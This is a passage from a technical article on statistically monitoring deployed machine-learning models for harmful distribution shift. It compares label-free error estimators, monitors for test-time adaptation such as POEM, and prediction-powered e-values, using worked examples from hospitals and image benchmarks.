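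If the lender plans to replace the model after 100,000 applications, it can compromise by using an e-detector with b = 2 million, which has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm before then. This e-detector needs 14.5 nats of evidence to raise an alarm at any time, while the restarting shares need 19.8 near the end of that period. Using it is equivalent to dividing one unit of wealth equally among 100,000 start times, which is possible only because the number of start times is known.

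## Estimating errors in place of missing labels to detect harmful shift

The monitors in the last two sections raise an alarm when the inputs change, whether or not the model still works. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, gives an example with a model that predicts income from census data. The average inputs in Washington, DC and in South Dakota differ from those in California by similar amounts. The model's error rate is 17.1% in California, 14.9% in DC and 27.8% in South Dakota, so only the move to South Dakota calls for an alarm.

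### Monitoring the error rate with labels

To define harmful shift exactly, choose a loss between 0 and 1 for each prediction. For a classifier this can be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, which makes the expected loss, or risk, equal to the error rate. Let $R_0$ be the risk in the reference period and $R_k$ the risk at step k after deployment. The running risk at time t is

$$\bar R_t = \frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k .$$

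The operator picks a tolerance ε, and the null hypothesis is that $\bar R_t \le R_0 + \varepsilon$ at every t. A shift is harmful if it pushes the running risk above this limit at any time.

Podkopaev and Ramdas test this null with labelled data:

1. Before deployment, use the labelled reference sample to compute an upper confidence bound U on $R_0$, which is too low with probability at most $\delta_S$.
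2. After each new label, update $L_t$, the lower end of a confidence sequence for the running risk. The probability that $L_t$ is ever too high is at most $\delta_T$.
3. Raise an alarm when $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

If the null is true and both bounds hold, then $L_t \le \bar R_t \le R_0+\varepsilon \le U+\varepsilon$ at every $t$, so the method raises no alarm. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$. The method requires a bounded loss and independent observations, but the distribution can change in any way at every step.

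In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas fed corrupted handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones and tested for a 10-point rise in error. Of the corruptions they tried, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although a person would probably find that one the easiest to ignore.

The bounds take time to tighten, which delays the alarm. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) gradually added noise to images and gave this monitor one label per step. The true risk passed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 800.

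### Why the running average reacts slowly

The definition of the running risk causes a further delay. Suppose a classifier works normally for $t_0$ steps and its risk then rises to $R_1$. After m more steps, the running risk is above the limit only if

$$m > \frac{\varepsilon\, t_0}{R_1 - R_0 - \varepsilon}.$$

If the error rate rises from 12% to 27% and the tolerance is 5 points, the null becomes false only once m exceeds half of $t_0$. After 10,000 normal patients, the classifier can therefore misdiagnose more than a quarter of the next 5,000 while the null is still true. A better confidence sequence can't shorten this delay, because any earlier alarm would be a false alarm.

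One remedy in Podkopaev and Ramdas is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any test rejects. Like an e-detector, this procedure bounds the average run length from below, by 1/δ if each test has error level δ.

Cao uses the null hypothesis that the expected loss at each step, given the past, never exceeds a fixed limit τ. A bettor can test it by multiplying their wealth by 1 + λ(loss − τ) at each label, with λ between 0 and 1/τ. If τ is 17% and the error rate rises to 27%, the best λ increases log wealth by about 0.031 nats per label on average. An e-detector with an average run length of 10,000 then needs about 295 labels, however long the model worked normally beforehand. However, a single bad day violates this null, even if the running average of the loss stays below τ.

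### Predicting the errors

Without labels, the monitor can't compute the model's losses. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model, the error estimator, to predict the first model's loss from the input. This can be easier than predicting the label. For example, if a pneumonia classifier does badly on X-rays from intensive care, the error estimator only has to recognise that an X-ray came from intensive care.

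The simplest approach replaces the true losses in the labelled monitor with predicted ones. This plug-in monitor has no guarantee, because it lower-bounds the average predicted loss, which may differ from the average true loss by any amount after a shift.

Amoukou and colleagues place a weaker requirement on the error estimator. It has to rank most high-loss inputs above most low-loss ones, but doesn't need to predict the size of the loss. They choose two thresholds using labelled reference data. A loss E is high if it exceeds q, and an input is suspect if its predicted loss exceeds the second threshold. They search a grid of threshold pairs, discard those where more than 20% of suspect inputs have low loss, and keep the pair that marks the largest share of high-loss inputs as suspect.

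Suppose the pneumonia classifier is wrong about 12 of every 100 reference X-rays, and the error estimator marks 11 of the 100 as suspect. The estimator catches 9 of the 12 mistakes (75%), and the other 2 of the 11 X-rays it marks (18%) are false alarms.

The monitor then tests whether the share of high-loss inputs has risen by more than the tolerance. For a classifier with a loss of 0 or 1, this share is the error rate. For a model that predicts house prices, it might be the share of predictions that are off by more than $50,000. That share can rise while the average error falls, so this definition of harm differs from the one Amoukou and colleagues use for the labelled monitor.

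### The lower bound and its assumption

Write S = 1 for a suspect input and S = 0 for any other, $P_k$ for probabilities at step k, and $P_0$ for probabilities in the reference period. At each step, the share of high-loss inputs satisfies

$$
\begin{aligned}
P_k(E>q) &= P_k(S=1,\,E>q) + P_k(S=0,\,E>q)\\
&\ge P_k(S=1,\,E>q)\\
&= P_k(S=1) - P_k(S=1,\,E\le q).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line splits the high-loss inputs into those the error estimator flags and those it misses. The second drops the missed ones. The third rewrites the flagged high-loss inputs as all flagged inputs minus those flagged wrongly. The derivation is always valid, including after averaging over steps 1 to t.

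The monitor can count suspects without labels, but it can't count false suspects. **The assumption enters here.** Amoukou and colleagues assume that, at every time t, the average share of false suspects since deployment is no larger than in the reference period:

$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^t P_k(S=1,\,E\le q) \;\le\; P_0(S=1,\,E\le q).$$

Replacing the unknown share with the reference share gives

$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^t P_k(E>q) \;\ge\; \frac1t\sum_{k=1}^t P_k(S=1) - P_0(S=1,\,E\le q).$$

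Both terms on the right can be estimated, the first with a confidence sequence and the second with an ordinary confidence interval. In the X-ray example, if 25% of new images are suspect, the error rate is at least 23% by this bound, before allowing for estimation error.

Using the same labelled data to choose the thresholds and to estimate the share of false suspects slightly weakens the method's guarantee. Because the search favours threshold pairs with few false suspects in that sample, the estimate tends to be too low. Using separate labelled data for the estimate would remove this bias.

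### A harmless shift that triggers an alarm

In the reference data, grainy X-rays came mostly from intensive care, where the classifier often failed, so the error estimator learned to associate grain with errors. The hospital then buys a portable scanner for outpatients. Its images are grainy, but the classifier is wrong about only 10% of them. The error estimator marks them all as suspect. They make up 30% of all X-rays, and the other 70% are like the reference X-rays.

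The table compares this shift with a harmful one, in which suspect X-rays become twice as common but the error rates among suspects and non-suspects stay the same. All figures are percentages of X-rays.

| | Reference | Twice as many suspects | New scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspect and misclassified | 9 | 18 | 9.3 |
| Suspect but correct | 2 | 4 | 28.4 |
| Misclassified but not suspect | 3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
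| True error rate | 12 | 20.6 | 11.4 |
| "Lower bound" (all suspects minus 2) | 9 | 20 | 35.7 |

With the new scanner, the error rate falls slightly, but the supposed lower bound is three times the true value. The limit with a 5-point tolerance is 17%. The two confidence intervals based on the 1,000 reference X-rays add about 8.6 points of safety margin, which isn't nearly enough, so a false alarm becomes certain as the confidence sequence narrows.

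The harmful shift also breaks the assumption, because the share of false suspects doubles from 2% to 4%. This will often happen when suspects become more common, since some of the additional ones will be false. The lower bound of 20% is still correct here because the derivation dropped the missed mistakes, which make up 2.6% of X-rays, more than the 2-point increase in false suspects. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) use this slack to weaken the assumption, letting the share of false suspects grow by as much as the share of missed high-loss inputs. Their weaker assumption holds for the harmful shift in the table but not for the new scanner.

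Like any monitor that uses only inputs, this one also misses a pure concept shift, which leaves the share of suspects unchanged.

Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that their assumption always holds. In their experiments it held in about half of the cases, and in the rest the excess share of false suspects was often below one percentage point. Those figures describe the end of each data stream, but the assumption has to hold throughout. Chance would also produce a rate of about one half if the true share of false suspects had not changed. With 1,000 reference examples, an excess of one point matters little because the margin is 8.6 points. With 100,000, the margin shrinks to about 0.9 points, so a monitor with a tolerance of zero could raise a false alarm.

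### Two tests with different limits

Amoukou and colleagues compare the lower bound with two different limits. The first test uses an upper confidence bound on $P_0(E>q)$, the share of inputs in the reference period that have high loss. This test controls false alarms for the intended null if the assumption holds, but it has little power because the lower bound covers only the high-loss inputs that the error estimator catches, while the limit also includes those it misses. In the X-ray example, the lower bound starts at 9% and has to pass 12% plus the tolerance to raise an alarm.

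The second test uses an upper confidence bound on $P_0(S=1, E>q)$, the share of caught high-loss inputs. Its limit in the example is 9% plus the tolerance, so it raises alarms sooner. But its null hypothesis concerns only caught mistakes, which can become more common while the total error rate stays the same. Suppose the error rate stays at 12% and the share of false suspects at 2%, but the error estimator now catches every mistake. Caught mistakes rise from 9% to 12% of inputs, so the second test with zero tolerance will eventually raise an alarm, even though the assumption holds and the classifier is no worse.

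Some algebra makes the difference clearer. If we move the reference terms to one side, the first test raises an alarm when

$$\text{share of suspects now} \;>\; P_0(S=1) + P_0(S=0,\,E>q) + \varepsilon + \text{margins},$$

and the second when

$$\text{share of suspects now} \;>\; P_0(S=1) + \varepsilon + \text{margins}.$$

The second test is therefore the first test with a lower tolerance. In the X-ray example, a 5-point tolerance in the second test is equivalent to a 2-point tolerance in the first. Once the thresholds are fixed, the second test doesn't use the reference labels. It checks whether suspects have become more common, which is evidence about mistakes only if the assumption about false suspects holds.

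### What the experiments found

Amoukou and colleagues mostly report the second test, which they call the quantile detector, and compare it with the plug-in monitor, which they call the mean detector. Their first example uses CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and a classifier that does badly on blond men. The images are a random mix until step 4,990, and within a few steps after that almost all of them show blond men. The error estimator explained only about a third of the variance in the true errors. The mean detector raised its alarm much later than a version that used the true errors, while the quantile detector's lower bound stayed close to the bound computed from the true errors.

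For a larger test, they trained random forests on four tabular datasets after removing most examples of a certain kind, such as those with high values of one feature. They gradually returned the removed examples during monitoring. For Folktables, a set of US census data, they trained a model on each state's 2014 data and monitored it on other states and years. Power is the share of harmful shifts that a detector caught, and the false discovery proportion is the share of its alarms that were false.

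| Experiment | Detector | Power | False discovery proportion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tabular data, artificial shifts | Quantile | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| | Mean | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Folktables, natural shifts | Quantile | 0.48 | 0.019 |
| | Mean | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The results on artificial shifts favour the quantile detector less than they seem to. A shift counted as harmful for a detector if that detector raised an alarm when given the true errors. By this standard, 2,971 of the 7,273 shifts were harmful for the quantile detector but only 1,218 for the mean detector, so the mean detector had more chances to raise false alarms and fewer to raise correct ones. If the average results apply to all the shifts together, the quantile detector raised an alarm on about 7% of its harmless shifts and the mean detector on about 9%. Most of the gap between 0.11 and 0.41 therefore comes from the different definitions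 of harm.

The comparison on Folktables is fairer because a shift counted as harmful for both detectors if the model's error exceeded its error on the calibration data. The shift began at step 3,300, and the average alarm came 427 steps later for the quantile detector and 1,645 steps later for the mean detector. The quantile detector still missed about half of the harmful shifts. The first test had an even lower false discovery proportion on Folktables, at 0.004, but also much less power. It detected nothing on the California house prices, one of the four tabular datasets.

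Later work has been less favourable to monitoring without labels. Zhang and colleagues also ran the method of Schirmer and colleagues in the experiment with noisy images, and it never raised an alarm. They say the assumptions behind such methods are hard to validate.

### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to look for new inputs on which classifiers disagree even though they fit the reference data about equally well. The reference data can't show which classifier is right on those inputs. For each batch of new inputs, Detectron, an early method of this kind, trains a classifier to agree with the deployed model on the deployed model's training data but disagree with it on the batch.

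Amoukou and colleagues compared Detectron with their own method on one of the tabular datasets. With 2,000 new inputs, Detectron caught 96% of harmful shifts, but 61% of its alarms were false. Their method caught 40%, with 2% false alarms. In their example of how disagreement can mislead, patients move into a region that the reference data don't cover, where other classifiers can disagree with the deployed one even though it is right about every patient.

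*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) avoids the retraining with a method called D3M. The last layer of its classifier produces a probability distribution over class scores, and the monitor draws many alternative sets of predictions from it. For a batch of inputs, the monitor computes how often each set disagrees with the classifier's main predictions and keeps the highest disagreement rate. It repeats this for many batches of reference inputs to learn which rates are normal. In deployment, it raises an alarm if a new batch's rate is in the top α fraction of the reference rates.

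If the inputs haven't changed, a batch triggers a false alarm with probability about α. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that harmless shifts rarely trigger alarms, but only for an idealised version with two classes and an unchanged labelling rule. Their theorem counts a shift as harmless if no classifier that fits the reference data well disagrees with the deployed one more often on the new inputs than on the old ones, which is not the same as an unchanged error rate.

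They try to connect the two definitions with a lemma, which requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least 2(κ + ε). Here ε is a small error rate and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance, the largest change the shift causes in the probability of any event. But disagreement is an event, so its probability can't rise by more than κ, and no shift can meet the lemma's condition. The theory therefore doesn't rule out false alarms when the inputs change but the error rate doesn't.

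The experiments are more encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths using hospital records from before 2018 and monitored it on later half-year periods. The model's performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms. D3M detected 99% of harmful shifts with α = 10% and batches of 50 tissue images from a different hospital. On a small heart disease dataset, it detected 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 points across ten training runs, so the result depended heavily on the random seed.

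D3M's false-alarm rate applies only to a single batch. A hospital that tests an independent batch every day at α = 10% has a 96% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days, even if nothing changes. The highest disagreement rate in each batch could serve as the score in a rank martingale such as Kuang and Xia's, if the reference batches don't overlap. The false-alarm bound would then cover all batches together, but the null hypothesis would again be that the inputs haven't changed.

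## Monitoring a model that adapts itself to unlabelled data

The monitors described so far assume that the deployed model stays the same. Under test-time adaptation, a model keeps updating its parameters as unlabelled inputs arrive. A hospital that buys a new scanner could let its pneumonia classifier adjust to the new images without waiting for diagnoses. Adaptation may preserve accuracy, but it may also ruin the model. It makes monitoring harder too, because the scores come from a model that changes.

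### Why adaptation can make a model collapse

Without labels, the model has to learn from its own output. Many methods use predictive entropy, because classifiers tend to be more accurate when it is low. TENT, a standard method of this kind, adjusts a neural network's normalisation layers to lower the entropy of its predictions on new inputs.

But entropy is also zero if the model predicts the same class with certainty for every input. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, show this collapse with two classes of points on a line, normally distributed around −1 and 1. The classifier starts with the best possible boundary, at 0. Minimising entropy then moves the boundary until the classifier predicts −1 for every point, although the data haven't changed.

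A collapsed model resembles a very confident one if the monitor measures only entropy. TENT can also lower the entropy on unchanged inputs, so a monitor that compares new entropies with those from the reference period may raise an alarm when only the model has changed.

### Matching entropies instead of minimising them

Bar and colleagues propose protected online entropy matching (POEM), which tries to keep the distribution of entropies where it was before deployment. It first runs the original model on unlabelled reference inputs and records their entropies. For each new input, it computes the entropy Z under the current model and the share u of reference entropies at or below Z. It then tests whether u is uniform, using the same bet on the average rank as a conformal test martingale:

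$$b(u) = 1 + \varepsilon\left(u - \tfrac12\right), \qquad -2 \le \varepsilon \le 2,$$

where an online gradient method sets ε from earlier inputs.

The bet also tells the model how to change. Since b(u) averages 1 when u is uniform, it is itself a probability density, and it describes the distribution of u that the bettor expects. The corresponding cumulative distribution function is

$$Q(u) = \tfrac12\varepsilon u^2 + \left(1 - \tfrac12\varepsilon\right)u .$$

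If the bettor is right about the distribution of u, then Q(u) is uniform. POEM therefore looks up the reference entropy at rank Q(u) and takes a gradient step that moves the model's entropy on this input towards that value. Suppose ε = 1 and a blurred X-ray has a higher entropy than 80% of the reference images. The wealth grows by a factor of 1.3, and the target is the reference entropy at rank 0.72, so the step makes the model slightly more confident. With ε = 0, the target is the model's current entropy, so nothing changes. In the experiments, ε stayed near zero on unshifted images, so the model barely changed.

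The table shows average accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity for two standard image classifiers, a vision transformer and a ResNet-50. EATA, SAR and CoTTA are other adaptation methods.

| Method | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 51.7% | 31.4% |
| TENT | 62.2% | 25.5% |
| CoTTA | 55.3% | 23.9% |
| SAR | 64.0% | 36.0% |
| EATA | 64.1% | 38.6% |
| POEM | 67.4% | 38.9% |

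POEM did best on both classifiers in these 2024 experiments, though its lead over EATA on the ResNet-50 was small. The ResNet-50 did worse with TENT than with no adaptation. Bar and colleagues attribute CoTTA's poor results to a learning rate tuned for a different setting.

POEM was very sensitive as a monitor. When Bar and colleagues slightly brightened the images and switched adaptation off, the wealth reached about 10²⁰⁰. With adaptation on, the wealth grew much less and then levelled off, because the new entropies had become almost indistinguishable from the reference entropies. A flat wealth curve is therefore a sign that the entropies match again, but the predictions may still be wrong. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a label shift could also trigger updates the model doesn't need. For example, if flu becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same, the mix of easy and hard patients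 changes, and so do the entropies.

The false-alarm guarantee requires u to average 1/2 given everything that came before. An update triggered by chance changes the model's entropies, so it can violate this requirement even if the inputs haven't changed. POEM also introduces error by treating the reference sample's distribution as exact. With the 12,500 reference images in these experiments, the earlier estimate of 1/(2n) nats per score gives about 1.5 nats over the remaining 37,500 images, half of what an alarm at the 5% level requires. A much smaller sample would need a correction such as the one Shaer and colleagues later developed.

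### Tracking the error rate of a changing model

Schirmer and colleagues monitor the adapted model's errors instead. If p₀ is the original model and $p_k$ is the model at step k, their null hypothesis is that at every time t

$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^t R_k(p_k) \;\le\; R_0(p_0) + \epsilon ,$$

where $R_k(p_k)$ is the expected loss at step k given the earlier inputs and ε is now the tolerance. A model that has changed a great deal therefore satisfies the null as long as it still works.

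Without labels, the method needs a proxy that tends to be high when the loss is high. It uses the model's uncertainty, which is 1 minus its largest class probability. For a perfectly calibrated model, this equals the chance of an error on that input. Adapted models are often badly calibrated, so the method relies only on how uncertainty ranks the inputs. It treats an input as suspect if the model's uncertainty on it exceeds a threshold $\lambda_k$.

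The lower bound on the running error rate is the one from the error-estimator monitor of Amoukou and colleagues: the average share of suspects since deployment minus the share of false suspects in the reference data. The assumption behind it is weaker. Write $F_k$ for the share of inputs at step k that are suspect but correctly classified, and $M_k$ for the share that are misclassified but not suspect. Schirmer and colleagues assume that

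$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^t F_k \;\le\; F_0 + \frac1t\sum_{k=1}^t M_k ,$$

where $F_0$ is the share of false suspects in the reference data. The alarm limit is an upper confidence bound on the original error rate plus the tolerance. For losses that aren't simply 0 or 1, the lower bound gets an extra factor equal to the loss threshold, which makes it looser.

For the error rate, the true running error minus the lower bound is exactly $F_0$ plus the average of $M_k - F_k$, so the assumption holds if and only if the bound is correct. No weaker assumption could justify this bound, but this one is no easier to verify than the bound itself, and verifying it requires labels from the new data.

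### Recalibrating the threshold after each update

Adaptation can change the scale of the uncertainties. Suppose that most of the original model's errors have an uncertainty above 0.4 and that TENT then halves all uncertainties. With the old threshold of 0.4, the monitor would miss most errors. After every update, Schirmer and colleagues therefore run the new model on the same 1,000 labelled reference examples and choose the threshold that best separates its errors from its correct predictions. Their measure is the F1 score,

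$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}},$$

where TP counts suspect errors, FP suspect correct predictions and FN missed errors.

Like Amoukou and colleagues, they use one labelled sample both to choose the original threshold and to estimate $F_0$, so the estimate may be slightly too low. They also report that 100 reference examples work almost as well as 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with their upper bound on the original error rate. The formula for that bound includes a safety margin of 6 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 19 with 100.

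### When the alarm worked

Schirmer and colleagues tested the adaptation methods TENT, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. They allowed a 20% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is more lenient than the 5% in most of the earlier experiments.

| Data stream | What happened to the error rate | Result for all four methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, no shift | Stayed within the limit | No alarm |
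| ImageNet-C, heavy noise from the start | Exceeded the limit at once | Alarm in under 25 steps |
| Yearbook: portraits from 1970–2013, model trained on 1930–1969 | Exceeded the limit | Alarm |
| FMoW: satellite images from 2015–2017, model trained on 2002–2014 | Rose but stayed within the limit | No alarm |

On ImageNet-C, the alarm came within 25 steps, or 800 images, since each step was a batch of 32. When the noise increased gradually, the error rate still passed the limit with TENT, but later than without it. The label-free lower bound stayed close to the one computed with true labels, so the missing labels delayed the alarm only slightly.

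To induce a collapse, they ran TENT on slightly noisy images with a very high learning rate of 0.1. After a few updates, the model put every image in the same class, and the alarm followed soon afterwards. The monitor uses the collapsed model's own uncertainty, but it probably still works because it is recalibrated after each update. A model that always predicts the same one of 1,000 classes is wrong about nearly all the reference images, so the F1 score is highest when nearly every image is marked as suspect. The monitor then marks new images as suspect too. Recalibration in effect retests the model on labelled data, so the monitor would have more trouble with a model that still worked on the reference images and failed only on the new ones.

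The collapse also came early, when the running risk averaged over little history. The running risk changes slowly after a long quiet period, and successful adaptation can prolong that period. The tolerance of 20 points in this experiment would delay detection further. Schirmer and colleagues suggest that a bound on the average run length may suit applications where late detection is harmful.

### Where the assumption or the proxy failed

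The assumption held at most time steps in these tests. It failed slightly at the start of some streams, when the confidence sequence is widest and false alarms are least likely. It failed throughout only for the original, unadapted model under heavy noise. Without updates there was no recalibration, and too many correctly classified images exceeded the fixed threshold. An alarm was still justified because the true error rate was far above the limit. With a milder shift, the same failure could cause a false alarm.

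Uncertainty was a weak proxy for errors with T3A and STAD, two methods that adapt only the last layer of the network. At every step, both rescale the vectors that represent the classes, which initially makes the uncertainty similar for all images. Uncertainty then no longer separates errors from correct predictions, so the lower bound was too low to raise an alarm even under heavy noise. Replacing uncertainty with the distance from an image's features to the nearest class vector tightened the bound. The right proxy depends on the adaptation method, and an operator without labels cannot directly tell that a proxy is weak.

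Schirmer and colleagues also checked the stricter assumption of Amoukou and colleagues, under which missed errors can't offset false suspects. The assumption failed in nearly every setting. The corresponding monitor raised a false alarm on unshifted images with CoTTA and missed the heavy noise for three of the five models (four adapted, one unadapted). Schirmer and colleagues had extended this monitor to changing models and given it the same uncertainty proxy as their own, so these results don't test the original method, which monitors a fixed model and trains a separate error estimator.

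### False alarms caused by learning

A conformal test martingale compares each score with earlier ones, so the scores have to be exchangeable when nothing has changed. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, tested whether the scores are still exchangeable when a model learns from the same errors that its monitor uses. Their models forecast the next 96 values of a time series and later receive the true values, so labels do arrive, but late. The feedback loop is the same as in POEM, the design whose premise they say they examine.

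A frozen model makes each forecast, and a Kalman filter corrects it, updating the correction after every observation. The score is the sum of the squared errors at the 96 steps, each divided by the filter's current estimate of the error variance. The martingale grows when new scores rank high among earlier ones. The table shows how many of 60 simulated runs raised an alarm at the 5% level. A valid martingale would raise an alarm in at most 3 runs on average.

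| Simulation | What the model does | Runs with an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data in random order | Keeps its noise estimate fixed | 3 |
| | Keeps learning its noise estimate | 60 |
| Fresh outcomes for each forecast | Uses the true parameters | 2–3 |
| | Learns | 1–2 |
| Overlapping outcomes | Uses the true parameters | 58–59 |
| | Learns | 54–55 |

The first two rows show the effect of learning alone, because the data are exchangeable. The filter starts with a noise estimate that is far too high, and the estimate is still falling when monitoring begins. Dividing by a shrinking variance makes the scores rise, from an average of about 90 to 96 in a similar run with the data in their original order. New scores therefore rank above old ones, and the martingale grows as if the data had shifted. Han and colleagues prevented this by using a warm-up of 2,000 steps instead of 500, and their monitor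 then raised no alarms in 60 runs.

The other rows show a problem unrelated to learning. Each forecast covers 96 steps, so forecasts made one step apart share 95 outcomes. Their scores are sums over almost the same outcomes, with a correlation of 95/96, so they can't be exchangeable. Using only forecasts made 96 steps apart restores the guarantee when the model uses the true parameters. When each forecast had fresh outcomes, learning caused no excess alarms, so adaptation doesn't always break the martingale.

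Han and colleagues also tested the martingale on real data, using three forecasting models and five series, including weather, traffic and electricity use. It raised an alarm in all 180 runs, though at most 9 would be expected if the scores were exchangeable. Such series have daily cycles and trends, so many of these alarms may correctly detect that the scores aren't exchangeable without indicating any harm. The errors of the frozen models also triggered alarms in all 45 runs, so adaptation wasn't necessary to trigger them. When Han and colleagues kept only every 96th score, 3–4% of sequences produced an alarm, compared with 63–67% for equally many consecutive scores.

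Changing the detector didn't help. An e-detector raised an alarm on all 405 saved score sequences, even with a threshold of 100,000. WATCH, which reweights the reference data to allow for covariate shift, raised an alarm in all 180 runs, usually before the reweighting began.

These alarms can do damage if the system acts on them. An alarm triggered a reset that sharply increased the filter's uncertainty so that it would learn faster. After a brief disturbance in the weather data, this reset made the forecasts diverge for two of the three models. Removing only the reset cut the number of diverging runs from 60 to 1 out of 450 when outcomes arrived immediately. When outcomes were delayed, divergence was rare with or without the reset.

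### Real shifts that adaptation hides

Adaptation can also remove the evidence of a real shift. Han and colleagues added a lasting change to the outcomes and ran an e-detector for the next 960 steps. It raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs using the frozen model's errors, but in none using the adapted model's. It also raised no alarms on matching streams without the change. POEM's wealth levelled off for a similar reason, since the adapted model's entropies had returned to normal.

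An operator can avoid the feedback loop by computing scores with a frozen copy of the original model. The guarantees of the rank-based monitors then hold whatever the adapted model does, as long as the inputs arrive in random order when there is no shift. This applies to the ordinary and conditional conformal test martingales, the predictive rank martingale and the restarting portfolio, all of which lose their guarantees if their scores come from a model that keeps changing. But the frozen copy can't show whether the adapted model has collapsed, so the adapted model needs its own monitor.

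Schirmer and colleagues' monitor can fill that role because its null hypothesis concerns the average error rate, not exchangeability. Its confidence sequence allows the expected loss to depend on everything before it, including earlier updates to the model. Han and colleagues' results therefore don't undermine the monitor, and they note that other e-processes can test other nulls. The monitor's weakness is still the assumption about false suspects.

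POEM compares the adapted model's entropies with a fixed reference distribution, so it has no growing pool of old scores, but its null hypothesis still requires uniform ranks. Han and colleagues didn't test POEM. In Bar and colleagues' test on unshifted images, POEM's wealth stayed below 1, so the feedback loop caused no visible problem there. But those images came in random order, and successive video frames would be much more alike.

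With a few true labels from the new data, one could check the adapted model's errors directly. Zhang and colleagues have a risk monitor that combines true and predicted labels, and they list integrating it with test-time adaptation as future work.

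## Correcting predicted labels with a few true ones

Suppose a hospital can confirm the diagnosis of one patient in ten. A monitor could use only those patients, but that would leave out the models' predictions for the other nine. It could also fill in the missing labels with a model's predictions, called imputed labels, but these are biased if the model is. Prediction-powered correction uses the few true labels to remove the bias. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea for ordinary confidence intervals. These intervals are valid however bad the predictions are, and good predictions make them narrower.

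### Why imputed labels break an e-value

The pneumonia classifier is normally wrong about 12% of patients, and the hospital tolerates an error rate of up to τ = 15%. With all the labels, a bettor can test this limit with the factor used for Cao's null hypothesis, where the loss ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise:

$$e(\ell) = 1 + \lambda(\ell - \tau), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1/\tau .$$

If the error rate never exceeds τ, the expected factor is at most 1.

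Now suppose a second model, the error predictor, guesses the loss from the X-ray, and the bettor uses the guess ℓ̂ in place of ℓ. Write r for the true error rate and r̂ for the share of patients that the error predictor marks as misclassified. The expected factor becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[e(\hat\ell)] = 1 + \lambda(r-\tau) + \lambda(\hat r - r).$$

The last term is the error predictor's bias. Suppose that r is still 12% but r̂ is 20%. At λ = 0.4, the expected factor is 0.988 with true losses and 1.02 with imputed ones. The imputed wealth grows by about 0.009 nats per patient and reaches 20 after roughly 330 patients, although the classifier has not become less accurate. This false alarm becomes more likely the longer the test runs. An error predictor that underestimates errors can hide a harmful shift indefinitely.

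The imputed bet is a valid test of whether r̂ exceeds 15%, but its result describes only the error predictor. Drawing conclusions about the classifier from uncorrected predictions requires a further assumption, such as label shift, which underlies the imputed e-statistic of Tenzer and colleagues.

The same problem affects estimates. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) estimated the prevalence of diabetes from survey answers, with true diagnoses for 1% of people. The interval based on imputed diagnoses was narrow and missed the true value. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adds that researchers who treat predictions as true labels when planning a study overestimate its power and collect too few labels.

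### The corrected factor

Csillag and colleagues repair the bet by requesting labels at random. For each patient, the monitor does the following:

1. Predict the loss ℓ̂ from the input.
2. Toss a coin that lands heads with a known probability π, and request the true label only on heads. Let ξ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails.
3. Multiply the wealth by

$$e^{\text{pp}} = e(\hat\ell) + \frac{\xi}{\pi}\,\big[e(\ell) - e(\hat\ell)\big].$$

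The monitor starts with the imputed factor for each patient. If it has the patient's true label, it adds the difference between the factor computed from the true loss and the imputed one, multiplied by 1/π to account for the patients whose labels it didn't request.

To see that this removes the bias, fix the past, the patient's input and the true loss. Only the coin is still random, and ξ/π has an average of 1, so

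$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\text{pp}} \mid \text{past}, x, \ell\big] = e(\hat\ell) + \big[e(\ell) - e(\hat\ell)\big] = e(\ell).$$

Averaging over patients shows that the corrected factor has the same conditional mean as the fully labelled one. If the fully labelled wealth is a test supermartingale, the corrected wealth is one too, provided the corrected factors can't be negative. The proof holds even when the predictions are inaccurate, because it requires only that the monitor fix the error predictor before receiving the label. The monitor can therefore retrain the predictor after every label.

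Suppose the error predictor marks 20% of patients, half of them wrongly, and misses the classifier's errors on another 2%. The table shows the factors for λ = 0.05 and π = 10%.

| Patient | Share of patients | Factor without a label | Factor with a label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marked, and misclassified | 10% | 1.0425 | 1.0425 |
| Marked, but correctly classified | 10% | 1.0425 | 0.5425 |
| Not marked, but misclassified | 2% | 0.9925 | 1.4925 |
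| Not marked, and correctly classified | 78% | 0.9925 | 0.9925 |

In the second row, the wealth wrongly rises by about 4% for nine patients in ten and falls by almost half for the tenth. The average factor is 0.9925, the same as with the true loss. Over all patients, the expected factor is 1.0025 without the correction and 0.9985 with it.

The probability π must be known because the correction divides by it. If the hospital believes it labels 10% of patients but a laboratory loses half of the results at random, the monitor removes only half of the bias. The expected factor is then 1.0005, so false evidence builds up slowly. The coin flip must also be independent of the outcome, which fails if, for example, misdiagnosed patients are more likely to return.

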